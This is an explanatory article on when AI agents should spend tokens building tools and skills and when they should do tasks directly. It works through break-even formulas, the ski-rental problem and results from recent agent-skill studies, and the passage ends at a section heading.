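# When AI agents should invest in capability and when they should just do the task

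## The choice between starting work and first getting better at it

An agent with work to do can start at once or first get better at the work. A carpenter faces this choice when a job would go faster with a machine the workshop does not own. AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers now face it many times a day, and the right choice depends on the task.

An AI agent that must convert 200 files from an old format to a new one can do them one at a time, reading each file and writing out the new version. Or it can write a short program to convert them, test it on a few files, and then run it on all 200.

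An *agent* is a system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal. Most agents in recent research are language models that can run code and call other software. Converting the files one at a time is the *direct route*, which means doing the task with the capability the agent already has. Writing the program first is an *investment*, which means using time, money or computation now so that later work takes less of them, is done better or becomes possible. The program is a *tool*, a piece of software that the agent can run again on later tasks. Some of the files may be odd in ways that no short program covers, and the agent may write down how to spot and handle them. A *skill* is a set of stored instructions like these, which can include scripts and which an agent loads when it meets a certain kind of task.

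Language models read and write text in small units called *tokens*, and the number of tokens is the usual measure of what an agent costs to run. Suppose that reading and rewriting one file takes 3,000 tokens, so the direct route takes 600,000 for the batch of 200. Suppose also that writing and testing the program takes 40,000 tokens, and that running it on one file and glancing at the result takes 100. The program route then takes 60,000 tokens, a tenth as many. The 40,000 tokens are the *fixed cost*, which stays the same however often the agent uses the program, and the 100 tokens are the *cost per use*. With only ten files, the direct route would take 30,000 tokens and the program route 41,000, so the agent would do better to skip the program.

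So the choice depends a good deal on the *horizon*, the time or number of tasks over which the agent can still use what it has built. The horizon is 200 files if nobody will need such a conversion again. It is longer if another batch arrives each month, and it ends when the office changes its format.

*CUAWright* (2026), a paper on software for agents that operate a computer, describes a test in which an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to find a user's medical records from 2024 among the files on a desktop. The agent wrote a tool to combine all the images into one large picture, then read what it needed from that picture instead of opening each image in turn.

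### Indirect production

The choice is much older than AI. In *The Positive Theory of Capital*, a late nineteenth-century treatise, the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk describes a fisher who catches 3 fish a day by hand, or 1,095 a year. Someone lends the fisher 90 fish, a month's catch. The fisher spends that month making a boat and a net instead of fishing, then catches 30 fish a day for the other eleven months. The year's catch is 10,050 fish, 8,955 more than before, so the fisher is better off if the repayment is smaller than that increase.

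Anyone who stops to make a better tool needs enough to live on until the tool starts to help, and this matters as much as the tool itself. In Econlib's *Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk*, a short life of the economist, the people of a fishing village bear the wait themselves, going without a day's fish while they make nets, hooks and lines. An AI agent draws on its token budget and its user's patience while it prepares.

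An earlier chapter of the treatise, *The Nature of Capital*, makes the general claim that people get a greater result by producing goods in roundabout ways than by producing them directly. A peasant who lives some way from a spring can walk there and drink from a cupped hand whenever he is thirsty. Or he can make an axe, fell a tree and carve a pail that holds a day's supply. He can also take a still longer detour and lay hollowed trunks end to end to carry the water to his house. Böhm-Bawerk defined capital as the intermediate products that appear along such detours. He based his claim about roundabout production on practical experience and said that economic theory could not prove it.

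Böhm-Bawerk's claim covers only the detours that people choose wisely. A detour can be long without being productive, and most long ways of fetching water are worse than walking to the spring. Even for wise detours, he expected each added year to bring a smaller gain. In a table of invented figures, a year's work yields £15 with no capital, £35 with a one-year detour and £45 with a two-year one, while stretching the detour from nine years to ten adds only ten shillings (£0.50). Later economists applied similar reasoning to schooling and training, under the name of human capital.

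### Making work cheaper and making it possible

The peasant could drink without a pail, though with more effort. Other tasks are impossible until someone builds the tools for them, as in Böhm-Bawerk's example of a pair of spectacles. Nature supplies only siliceous earth and iron ore, and no amount of direct labour turns these into lenses and a frame. Somebody must first build furnaces, smelt glass and steel, and make instruments for grinding.

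AI agents make both kinds of investment. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, an article by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives an example of each. Claude can sort a list by writing out the sorted version token by token, but running an ordinary sorting program takes far less computation. In the other example, Claude understood PDF documents well but had only a limited ability to edit them. A skill with form-filling instructions and a ready-made script that extracts a form's fields enabled it to fill in PDF forms.

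The sorting program produces the same list as sorting directly, so it is worth having if it lowers the total cost. That test doesn't work for the PDF skill, because the agent can't do the task without it and there is no direct cost to compare against. Treating the missing route as infinitely expensive would justify any spending on the skill, even for a form that nobody needs. The agent, or the person who deploys it, also has to estimate what the finished task is worth, subtract the full cost of getting there, and compare the result with the best alternative, which may be giving the job to someone else or leaving it undone. If the finished task is valuable enough, a single use can justify the whole fixed cost of the skill.

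The line between the two kinds depends on the agent's limits. If the agent with 200 files has a budget of 200,000 tokens, it can no longer convert them directly, which would take 600,000, and a program that previously only saved tokens now makes the job possible. Errors can have the same effect. An agent that converts each file correctly 99 times in 100, with independent errors, has only about a 13% chance of converting all 200 without a mistake. A user who can accept a few bad files will see the program as a convenience, but for one who needs every file right and can't check them, a well-tested program may be the only way.

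### Tools, skills and compute

An AI agent can acquire tools, skills and computing power, and it obtains and stores each of them differently.

Because tools are code, an agent with access to a file system can write a script while working and keep it. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes agents that save working code as functions to call again. In *SkillCraft* (2026), a study of how well agents learn to use tools, the agent has one command for saving a repeated workflow as a named macro, with variables in place of specific inputs, and another for running the macro on new inputs. Sometimes a person has to prompt the agent to save its code. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) describes how staff repeatedly saw Claude write the same script to apply the company's styling to slides, and asked it to save the script as a tool for itself.

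Skills are mostly documents. Under the open standard Agent Skills, a skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file with a name, a description and instructions. The folder can also contain scripts and reference material. At the start of a session the agent reads only the names and descriptions, and it opens the rest when a task seems to match. According to Anthropic, a skill's name and description take about 50 tokens, the full instructions about 500, and a reference file 2,000 or more. The names and descriptions of hundreds of skills therefore take up fairly little context.

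*Phronix* (Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets agents build up a store of tools and skills. A tool does the same thing every time it is called, while a skill guides the agent's judgement about when to call it. One agent had to add performance tracing to a genomics application. Installing the tracing software on that machine always required the same extra build option, so the installation became a tool. Choosing which functions were worth tracing required judgement, so the advice on that stayed a skill.

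Computing power, or *compute*, is harder to store. An agent gets more of it by renting machines, running copies of itself in parallel, or generating more text before it answers. An unused processor hour is lost, and Fan, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that extra computation at the time of answering is gone once the task ends. Only what the computation produces lasts, such as a search index or a tested script. An agent may therefore want more compute, but it also has to use compute to acquire tools and skills.

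### What lasts from one session to the next

A person who converts 200 files by hand gets faster along the way and still has some of that skill a month later. A language model usually keeps nothing between sessions unless the agent or a person writes it down. Its knowledge is stored in its *weights*, the numbers that training sets, and these normally stay fixed afterwards. Whatever a user supplies later goes into the prompt. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) describes how the model reads the prompt afresh on every request and the system discards it when the request ends. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, every session begins with a fresh context window, the text that the model can take into account. Two kinds of file carry knowledge between sessions: instructions that people write and notes that Claude writes for itself. Anthropic's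 *Memory tool*, a feature for storing such notes, comes with a standing instruction to the model to assume interruption and record its progress.

Devarajan and colleagues gave the tracing task to Claude Code, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model and without their own system. The agent produced a working trace after issuing 39 shell commands, but it saved none of them as a script. Many could not be run again unchanged because they named folders or files that existed only for that session. The agent also learned which build option the tracing software needed and that the default compiler failed, but it recorded neither fact. Because nothing was saved, a second run would have to repeat the same 50 calls and process the same 2.84 million tokens of input.

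The loss can also occur within a single task. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents wrote near-duplicates of their own earlier scripts in up to 68% of tasks, partly because they couldn't reuse scripts they had run without saving. In their review *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changes to what surrounds the model, including stores of memory and skills, and not from changes to the model.

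Developers can also improve a model by training it further, which changes its weights. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptation of Agentic AI* that training takes substantial computation but gives broad flexibility, while improving the model's tools takes less but is limited by what the unchanged model can do. People normally do the training, but Fan and colleagues report that a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights without a training run and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had not seen. Such an edit takes computation once and adds none to each answer. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

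### Five quantities

Whether an investment is worthwhile depends on the fixed amount of resources it takes, how much it saves on each use, the number of uses, the delay before the savings begin, and the risk that it fails.

The fixed cost covers more than writing the tool. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) presents a method that turns records of an agent's past runs into a fixed program, and counts the example runs as part of the cost of building it.

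The saving per use is the cost of doing one task directly minus the cost per use, or 2,900 tokens for the files. Storage can reduce this saving. When Devarajan and colleagues' system had accumulated about 1,150 tools, their descriptions took up about 95,000 tokens in every request, and the designers had to put the tools behind two general commands. If the investment makes possible a task that the agent couldn't do before, the value of the result minus the cost per use replaces the saving.

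The number of future uses is often a guess. *Compiling Agent Traces* concludes that a request that comes up only a few times is cheaper to leave to the agent. In the tests that *CUAWright* reports, the agent created 776 executable files and ran 192 of them, about a quarter, more than once. That share understates the value of the other files, since a script may process hundreds of items in a single run.

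Investing first causes a delay, which the fisher's loan had to cover. The agent converts no files while it writes and tests its program, so a lower total for the batch doesn't help a user who needs ten files within the minute. Later savings are also worth less because they may no longer be needed.

An investment can fail outright and still use up the agent's resources. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026), which treats the same problem for agents that work through a screen, counts the resources spent on failed attempts to build a program as well as successful ones. An agent that succeeds half the time needs, on average, two attempts per working tool. In five of the first eight sessions in which Fan and colleagues' model tested its edits on reserved problems before submitting them, it withdrew the edit and stayed as it was. Those failures were fairly harmless, but a conversion program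 that handles 180 files correctly and silently spoils the other 20 can be worse than no program at all.

If delay and risk are small enough to ignore and the task is feasible either way, the number of uses needed to break even is the up-front effort of the investment divided by the effort it saves per use.

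## How many uses repay a tool or skill

Let F be the fixed cost of a tool, c_direct the cost of one task by the direct route, and c_tool the cost per use. After N tasks, the direct route has cost N × c_direct and the tool has cost F + N × c_tool. The two totals are equal at the *break-even number*:

N* = F / (c_direct − c_tool)

For the file-conversion program, the break-even point is 40,000 / (3,000 − 100), or about 13.8 files. By the fourteenth file, the program has used 41,400 tokens, while the direct route would have used 42,000. Each later file saves another 2,900 tokens. The average number of tokens per file, F/N + c_tool, is 300 for a batch of 200 and 120 for a batch of 2,000, and it never drops below the 100 tokens that each run takes.

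*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to programs that a language model writes once and that then run without it. One test involved turning requests in ordinary language into function calls. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens and running it took none, while asking the model directly took 552 tokens per request. The code therefore breaks even at about 17 requests, and at 1,000 requests the direct route takes 57 times as many tokens.

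N counts only the tasks that come after the tool exists. An agent often does the first task directly and builds the tool from what it learned, and it would have paid for the first task anyway. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* on 87 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark of practical jobs for agents with skills. Their system turns the record of one completed run into programs and written steps for later runs. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the conversion cost $67 for all the tasks, and repeating each task once saved $64, so the second repetition repaid the cost. With the larger Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were $116 and $79, so the second repetition was again enough.

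Ni and colleagues also had the model write the programs before any run. On 58 of 84 tasks, writing the programs and using them once took more tokens than working directly, partly because the model had guessed wrongly about the values its programs would have to handle.

### When no number of uses is enough

If a task costs as much with the tool as without it, the saving per use is zero and the agent never recovers the fixed cost. If the tool costs more per use, the formula gives a negative number, and each use adds to the loss.

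*EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested skill writing on 12 tasks, using an agent called OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The agent wrote a skill either before trying the task or after a first attempt, then did the task in a fresh workspace with the skill available. Runs with a skill used no fewer tokens and cost no less than runs without one, so reuse could never recover the tokens or money used to write the skill. But they were faster, so a skill written in advance broke even on time after 14 uses, and one written after a first attempt did so after 9.

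A tool therefore has a separate break-even number of uses for each resource. Getting a single number requires putting a price on an hour of waiting and adding it to the bill for tokens.

An attempt to cut costs can fail in the same way. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) describes cutting a 4,550-token skill to between 2,080 and 3,566 tokens. The versions rewritten by a model cost $5.40 to prepare for 40 tasks. Yet every shortened version cost $0.0004 to $0.0013 more per task than the original. Total tokens per task hardly depended on the skill's length, and the provider billed 95% of input tokens at its reduced rate for recently processed text.

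### An expensive model makes the tool and a cheap one uses it

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for having one model make a tool and another use it. In its system, LATM, OpenAI's GPT-4 writes a tool once, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo uses it from then on. At the time, a call to GPT-4 cost more than 15 times as much as a call to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

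GPT-4 is given three solved examples of a task and writes a Python function that solves them, trying again if the code produces an error. It then writes tests from three more examples. These tests check the function and also show how to turn a question in words into a function call. GPT-4 packages the function with these demonstrations. For each new question, GPT-3.5 only has to write the function call, which the computer then runs. To schedule a meeting, for instance, GPT-3.5 passes everyone's free hours to the function, which finds the overlap.

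Let C be the price of a GPT-4 call and c the price of a GPT-3.5 call. Answering n questions with GPT-4 costs about nC, while LATM costs about nc plus a few times C to make the tool. Suppose making the tool takes ten GPT-4 calls and C is 15c. The tool then costs 150c to make and saves 14c per question, so it repays its cost on the eleventh question.

A third model, the dispatcher, decides whether an existing tool fits each incoming question. If none does, GPT-4 or a person answers it, and the system saves these questions until it has enough examples to make a new tool. With tools for six kinds of task, the dispatcher picked the right one about 95% of the time.

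Developers can also pay a fixed cost to train a model for a task. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) puts the cost of training a small model to follow one company procedure at $50 to $80, and the break-even point at 500 conversations or fewer, compared with giving a large model the procedure in its prompt. The calculation assumes a rented processor that handles many conversations at once, so a company with little traffic would pay for idle hours and need more conversations to break even.

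### Cost per successful task

GPT-3.5 could also answer without a tool, an option that the comparison with GPT-4 leaves out. That costs about c per question, the same as with the tool, so the formula gives no break-even number. But GPT-3.5 scheduled only 18.9% of the meetings correctly without the tool, compared with all of them with it.

Dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success corrects for this. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use this ratio to compare models. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average, so a correct result costs c/p. The break-even number, now counted in successful tasks, becomes

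N* = F / (c_direct/p_direct − c_tool/p_tool)

How soon a tool pays for itself depends heavily on what the agent would otherwise have done. A correctly scheduled meeting costs 5.3c with GPT-3.5 alone and 1c with the tool, so the tool's fixed cost of 150c is recovered on the 35th meeting. GPT-4 alone was right 55.6% of the time, or 27c per correct answer, and compared with that the tool pays for itself on the sixth meeting.

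Where the direct route never succeeds, Erol and colleagues use the cost of hiring a human expert as the comparison.

The ratio also assumes that somebody can recognise a wrong answer and order another attempt. If the first attempt is final, the calculation must include the value of a success, V. Each use of the tool then gains V × (p_tool − p_direct) + c_direct − c_tool, and dividing F by this gain gives the break-even number of uses. *SkillRevise* (2026), which describes a method for repairing model-written skills, ties the break-even point to the value of a success this way. Agents solved 53 of 86 tasks with repaired skills and 34 with skills from a standard skill-writing tool, using about the same number of tokens per run (36,600 against 37,900). Nearly all of the benefit came from the extra successes, so repairing skills would be worth little on tasks where failure has no consequences.

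### Failed builds, upkeep and search

If each attempt to build a tool costs F and works with probability q, a working tool costs F/q on average. Cai and colleagues had each model try five times to make a tool for each task. GPT-4 succeeded three times out of five on meeting scheduling, which raises the expected fixed cost from 150c to 250c and the break-even point against GPT-4 from the sixth meeting to the tenth. GPT-3.5 failed all five times on that task and on two others, so using it to build those tools would not have saved money.

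Checking a tool before keeping it adds to F but can reduce the tokens needed for every later use. Ni and colleagues' system replays each set of programs in a clean copy of the workspace and sends any errors back for repair. Where this step changed the programs, the repaired versions used 59% fewer tokens than the unrepaired ones with Sonnet and 36% fewer with Opus.

A finished tool still needs upkeep. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) deals with skills that explain how to use a particular piece of software. A new release can make such a skill wrong without causing an error message that would prompt a repair. If upkeep takes U tokens a month and the agent uses the tool n times a month, the saving per use falls by U/n. Suppose checking the conversion program takes 20,000 tokens a month. That is 100 tokens per file if the agent converts 200 files a month, but 4,000 if it converts five. The program saves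 only 2,900 tokens per file, so in the second case the agent would do better to drop it.

Maintaining a skill library can cost very little. In *SkillOps* (2026), a maintenance pass that merges and removes poor skills takes about 10,800 tokens, or $0.0026, for a library of 2,000 skills. According to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of such libraries, turning this maintenance off lowered the system's success rate on simulated household tasks from 79.5% to 71.9%. Over very short horizons, however, the survey says maintenance does not have time to repay its cost.

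The agent also has to find the tool, so every model call includes a list of names and descriptions. Lin, Li and colleagues, whose study the rest of this section covers, put the length of this list at 50 to 100 tokens per skill. If only one call in 100 uses a given skill, the model processes 5,000 to 10,000 tokens of that skill's listing for each use.

Large libraries create a worse problem, because agents often fail to open the skills they need. In *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), adding 1,000 irrelevant skills to a library raised the share of runs in which the agent opened no skill from 9.2% to 50.8%. The share of relevant skills that agents opened fell from 73.5% to 27.6%. At the lower rate, an agent uses a skill in about one of every three or four tasks that call for it, so the skill takes far longer to save as much work as it took to build.

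All these costs fit into one formula. Let s be the saving per successful task, h the chance that the agent finds the tool when it would help, and k the cost of upkeep and listing per task of that kind. Then

N* = F / (q × (h × s − k))

If the files for conversion arrive one at a time, the agent has to find the program again for each one. With q at 0.8, h at 0.9 and k at 110 tokens, this raises the break-even number from 14 files to 20. The increase is modest because the program saves so much on each file. The same overheads can cancel out the entire benefit of a tool that saves little per use.

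### What the MUSE-Autoskill study measured

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both what agents spend on making skills and what they spend afterwards. The MUSE-Autoskill agent, from ByteDance, writes skills, tests some of them, keeps notes on how each one performs and revises those that fail. The study compared it with Claude Code, Codex and Hermes. All four agents ran on GPT-5.5, so the differences between them come from the software around the model.

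MUSE-Autoskill, Claude Code and Codex each first tried 75 SkillsBench tasks without skills. When a run went well enough to learn from, the agent turned it into a skill and then did the same task five more times with that skill. A program checked the output files. The costs below are medians over the tasks for which each agent produced a skill, and the last two columns are calculated with the break-even formula.

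| Agent | Tokens to create the skill | Tokens per run without it | Tokens per run with it | Use that repays the tokens | Use that repays the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Autoskill | 364,000 | 579,000 | 499,000 | fifth | first |
| Claude Code | 557,000 | 503,000 | 352,000 | fourth | second |
| Codex | 446,000 | 325,000 | 922,000 | never | first |

MUSE-Autoskill used 364,000 tokens on each skill and saved 80,000 per run, so it broke even after about 4.6 runs. Claude Code used more tokens on each skill but saved 151,000 per run, so it broke even one run sooner.

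Codex used nearly three times as many tokens with its skills as without them, but its run time fell from 944.5 to 423.1 seconds. Creating the skill took 229.4 seconds, less than a single use saved. The number of turns, or rounds of model output and tool use, rose from 12 to 25 per run. Each turn adds to token use because the model rereads the accumulated history. *SkillLearnBench* (2026), which compares ways of generating skills, attributes over 97% of the cost of solving tasks to input tokens, and the savings from skills mainly to their effect on the number of turns. MUSE-Autoskill and Claude Code both took fewer turns with their skills.

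Lin and colleagues write that a MUSE-Autoskill skill "breaks even after roughly three reuses" in tokens. Their baseline is the benchmark's human-written skills, with which the agent used 638,000 tokens per run. The MUSE-Autoskill skill saves 139,000 tokens per run against that baseline, so the 364,000 tokens spent on it are recovered after 2.6 runs. This is the right comparison for someone thinking of replacing a human-written skill, but someone with no skill at all should expect to break even only on the fifth use.

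The skill recovers the tokens spent creating it sooner if we count only successful tasks. On these tasks, MUSE-Autoskill scored 74.9% without skills and 85.2% with its own. If we treat the scores as success rates, a successful task took about 773,000 tokens without the skill and 585,000 with it. At a saving of 188,000 tokens per success, the skill recovers its creation tokens by the second success. The human-written skills raised the score to 81.2% but also used more tokens, so each success took 786,000, slightly more than without a skill.

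The same correction doesn't justify the extra tokens for Codex, whose score rose only from 71.5% to 75.8%. If each task allowed a single attempt, the extra 597,000 tokens per run would be worthwhile only for someone who valued a success at about 14 million tokens or more, leaving aside the time saved.

#### Accuracy and the tasks without a skill

MUSE-Autoskill and Codex each failed to produce a usable skill for 28 of the 75 tasks, and Claude Code failed for 31. Lin and colleagues counted those tasks as zero in the overall scores for self-made skills.

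| Agent | Without skills | With human-written skills | With its own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Autoskill | 46.95% | 59.67% | 53.42% |
| Codex | 44.80% | 57.58% | 47.52% |
| Claude Code | 42.43% | 56.15% | 44.27% |
| Hermes | 37.24% | 48.02% | not tested |

MUSE-Autoskill initially scored zero on its 28 missing tasks, since its 74.9% on the other 47 accounts for its entire average of 46.95%. Its own skills therefore helped it do tasks it could already do at least some of the time, more reliably and with fewer tokens, but didn't enable it to do any new ones. The overall scores imply that human-written skills did, raising the agent from zero to about 24% on those 28 tasks. Token counts on the other 47 would not show this gain.

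The study's fixed costs exclude runs that led nowhere. Agents mostly spent tokens on creating a skill only after a run worth learning from, so they usually hadn't spent any on writing a skill when a run failed. The run would have failed whether or not the agent planned to write anything, which is a reason not to count its tokens toward the skill.

On 100 instances from *SkillLearnBench*, MUSE-Autoskill's accuracy rose from 43% to 48% with its own skills and to 72% with human-written ones. In a separate test on the same benchmark, Lin and colleagues gave the agent human-written skills and compared runs with and without its notes from earlier instances of the same task. With the notes, it solved 64 of 100 instances at the first attempt, compared with 48 without them, and used 11% fewer tokens per run.

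#### How far the figures carry over

The SkillsBench part of the study tested each skill on the task it came from, which probably overstates how useful the skills are. Lin and colleagues inspected the 50 skill packages that MUSE-Autoskill had written and found no stored answers, but some packages assumed particular file names, folders or ranges of numbers. Even on its own task, a skill for controlling a heating system failed: it relied on a calibration method that had worked in the original run, and the agent's score fell from 80% to 20% when it used the skill.

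Ni and colleagues changed the input data or a stated parameter in tasks so that the old answer was wrong. With stored programs, agents still used 72% to 82% fewer tokens than when working from the skill alone, with similar accuracy. Three of the programs gave wrong answers because they contained fixed values from the first run. Stored programs can therefore still save tokens when the data changes, at least for tasks the agent had solved the first time.

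These token figures are medians, but the total bill depends on the mean. In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), agents with skills used 1.09 times as many tokens as agents without them at the median across 49 tasks, but 1.91 times as many on average, because token use rose sharply on a few tasks. A median saving of 80,000 tokens could conceal similar outliers. Token counts also don't translate directly into money, since more than half of MUSE-Autoskill's input without skills was cached text, which providers usually bill at a discount.

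Part of a measured saving may also have nothing to do with what the skill contains. In Peng and colleagues' experiment on four tasks, a real skill raised the score by 4 points and an empty one raised it by 20. These were single runs, so chance may explain much of the gap, but the fresh start and changed prompt that come with a skill may also help.

#### Skills that another agent can use

Lin and colleagues also gave the finished skills to Hermes without adapting them. Hermes's score on the 75 tasks rose from 37.24% to 51.90% with MUSE-Autoskill's skills, compared with 48.02% with human-written skills. On the 47 tasks that the skills covered, Hermes's median run time fell from 336 to 263 seconds.

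When agents share a tool or skill, it only has to be made once, and every agent's uses count towards breaking even. Five agents that each save 80,000 tokens on one task recover the tokens spent making a MUSE-Autoskill skill, just as one agent does by doing the task five times. The maker can also be a stronger model than the users, as in LATM. Ni and colleagues passed programs made with Opus to three cheaper models, whose scores rose by 16 to 25 percentage points while their token use fell by 72% to 81%.

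Skills created by one agent don't always help another. Claude Code's skills raised Hermes to 45.97%, but with Codex's skills Hermes scored 37.01%, slightly below its result with no skills. Codex's skills covered as many tasks as MUSE-Autoskill's, so the difference lay in the skills themselves. It is worth measuring what a skill saves another agent before counting that agent's tasks towards the break-even number.

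## Deciding before future demand is known

An agent often has to decide whether to build a tool before knowing how many times it will use it. The file-conversion program is worth building if there are at least fourteen files to convert, but when a user sends a single file, even the user may not know whether 3 more will follow or 300.

Computer scientists call this the *ski-rental problem*. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for B, without knowing how many days the season will last. Someone who knew it would last D days would rent if D were below B and otherwise buy on the first day, paying the smaller of D and B. This minimum cost is called the *hindsight optimum*. According to *Higher-dimensional Golden Section, Generalized Fibonacci Sequence, and Multiple Online Leasing* (2026), the problem first came up in the design of computers whose processors share memory, and a later paper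 by Richard Karp introduced the ski example.

### Renting until the rent equals the price

Under the *break-even rule*, the skier rents for B − 1 days and buys on day B if the season is still going. If the season ends sooner, the skier has paid only rent, which is also the best choice in hindsight. If it reaches day B, the skier pays B − 1 in rent and B for the skis, a total of 2B − 1 however long the season lasts. The best choice in hindsight costs B, so the ratio is 2 − 1/B, or 1.9 for skis that cost ten days' rent.

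No deterministic rule, meaning one that makes no random choices, has a better guarantee. Such a rule sets a day t on which the skier will buy, and its worst case is a season that ends that same day. The skier then pays t − 1 + B. If t is at most B, the lowest possible cost was t, from renting every day, so the ratio is 1 + (B − 1)/t. This is smallest at t = B, where it equals 2 − 1/B. If t is later than B, the skier pays at least 2B when B would have been enough. If the skier never buys, the ratio has no upper limit, because the rent grows with the season.

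For an agent, the rent is the extra tokens it uses by doing a task directly, c_direct − c_tool, and the price is the fixed number of tokens, F, needed to build the tool. The agent works by hand until the extra tokens add up to F, and then it builds the tool. Suppose F is 40,000 and each file converted by hand takes 2,900 extra tokens. Thirteen files take 37,700 extra tokens, and the fourteenth would bring the total past 40,000, so the agent writes the program when that file arrives.

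| Files that arrive | Always direct | Program at once | Break-even rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15,000 | 40,500 | 15,000 |
| 14 | 42,000 | 41,400 | 79,100 |
| 200 | 600,000 | 60,000 | 97,700 |
| 2,000 | 6,000,000 | 240,000 | 277,700 |

The worst case is a batch of 14 files, where the rule takes 1.9 times the optimal effort. With 2,000 files, it takes only 16% more effort than writing the program at the start. The comparison also slightly understates the benefit of waiting, because by the fourteenth file the agent has thirteen worked examples, and Ni and colleagues found that programs written before any run often rested on wrong guesses.

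Agents face the same choice when managing their own running costs. Providers discount recently processed text only while they keep the prompt in storage, often for just a few minutes. Khailo (2026), in *Keeping the Cache Warm Pays*, worked out what an agent should do while it waits for a slow program or a person's approval. With Anthropic's models, it can pay a tenth of the input price every four minutes to keep the prompt in storage, or let it lapse and pay 1.25 times the input price to process it again. The two options cost the same if the pause lasts about 46 minutes. An agent that can't tell how long the pause will be could apply the break-even rule and stop refreshing the prompt after 46 minutes. It would then never pay more than twice the lowest possible cost.

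The choice can also recur within a session. Instead of paying to re-send its history with every call, an agent can pay a fixed price K to replace the history with a summary. In Schiavo (2026), *A Sharp Additive Bound for the Threshold Rule in Repeated Rent-or-Buy*, the agent summarises whenever the total cost of re-sending history since the last summary would reach K. If the history grows by 1,000 tokens a call and a summary costs as much as re-sending 28,000 tokens, the agent summarises on every seventh call, and no other interval is cheaper per call.

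This rule is also at most a factor of two worse than the hindsight optimum, but Schiavo proved that it usually does much better in long sessions. If the history grows at a constant rate, the rule exceeds the optimum by at most K, however long the session. Each change in the growth rate adds at most 2K to that gap. The rule does a full factor of two worse only in something like a burst of growth followed by none, with the session ending just after the agent writes a summary. The model doesn't account for any harm from details that the summary omits.

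### Choosing the day at random

The season that defeats the break-even rule ends on the day the skier buys. If the skier draws that day at random, no season fixed in advance can be sure to hit it. Karlin, Manasse and colleagues, in *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems*, found the best way to draw it. If we treat time as continuous, the skier buys at a time t between 0 and B with probability density

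p(t) = e^(t/B) / (B(e − 1))

Late purchases are therefore more likely than early ones. To find the expected cost, suppose the season has lasted until time x and continues for another instant. The chance that the skier buys at that instant adds to the expected cost at a rate of B × p(x) = e^(x/B)/(e − 1), and the chance that the skier is still renting adds (e − e^(x/B))/(e − 1). The sum is e/(e − 1), about 1.58, for every x up to B. So the expected cost is about 1.58 times the optimum for any season up to B, and it stops rising there because the skier has bought by then. Karlin and colleagues also proved that no randomised rule can guarantee less.

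The guarantee holds only on average. A skier who draws the first day as the day to buy, and then skis only once, pays B for one day of skiing. The guarantee also fails if demand depends on the draw. If a user stops sending files as soon as the agent has written its program, the agent faces the same worst case as under a deterministic rule.

### Adding a forecast

An agent may have some idea of future demand from a calendar, a backlog or a user's plans. The obvious rule is to buy at once if the forecast is B days or more, and otherwise to rent throughout. With a perfect forecast, this rule matches the best choice in hindsight. But if the forecast is three days and the season runs much longer, the skier keeps renting, and the loss grows without limit as the season lengthens.

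*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, revised from a 2018 conference paper) limits the loss from a wrong forecast by using a number λ between 0 and 1, with higher values for less trust in the forecast. The skier buys on day λB if the forecast is B days or more, and on day B/λ otherwise, with both rounded up to whole days. The cost is at most 1 + λ times the optimum if the forecast is correct, and at most 1 + 1/λ times the optimum for any forecast.

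Suppose the skis cost 100 and λ is 1/2. If the forecast is for a long season, the skier buys on day 50 and pays 149 in total. The lowest possible total is 100 if the forecast was right and 50 if the season ends that day. If the forecast is for a short season, the skier waits until day 200 to buy, and pays 299 instead of 100 if the season lasts that long. Setting λ to 1 gives the break-even rule, and a value close to 0 means trusting the forecast almost completely. For the conversion program, a λ of 1/2 means writing it on the seventh file if the forecast is for many files and on the twenty-eighth if it is for few.

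*On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) credits Wei and Zhang with a proof that no deterministic rule can improve one of these guarantees without weakening the other. Random choice improves both here too. When λ is 1/2 and skis are expensive, Kumar and colleagues' deterministic version costs at most 1.5 times the optimum after a correct forecast and 3 times after a bad one. Their randomised version lowers those limits to about 1.27 and 2.54.

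Past demand can serve as the forecast. Karlin and colleagues noticed that the computer programs they studied tended to produce either very short or very long "seasons", and that each program consistently produced one or the other. They therefore analysed a rule that uses only the previous season. If that season lasted longer than B, the skier buys at once. Otherwise, the skier follows the break-even rule. Over a series of seasons, this costs at most three times the optimum, apart from a fixed starting cost. Buying at the start of a short season may waste B, but this only happens after a season in which even the optimum cost B.

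### Beliefs about demand

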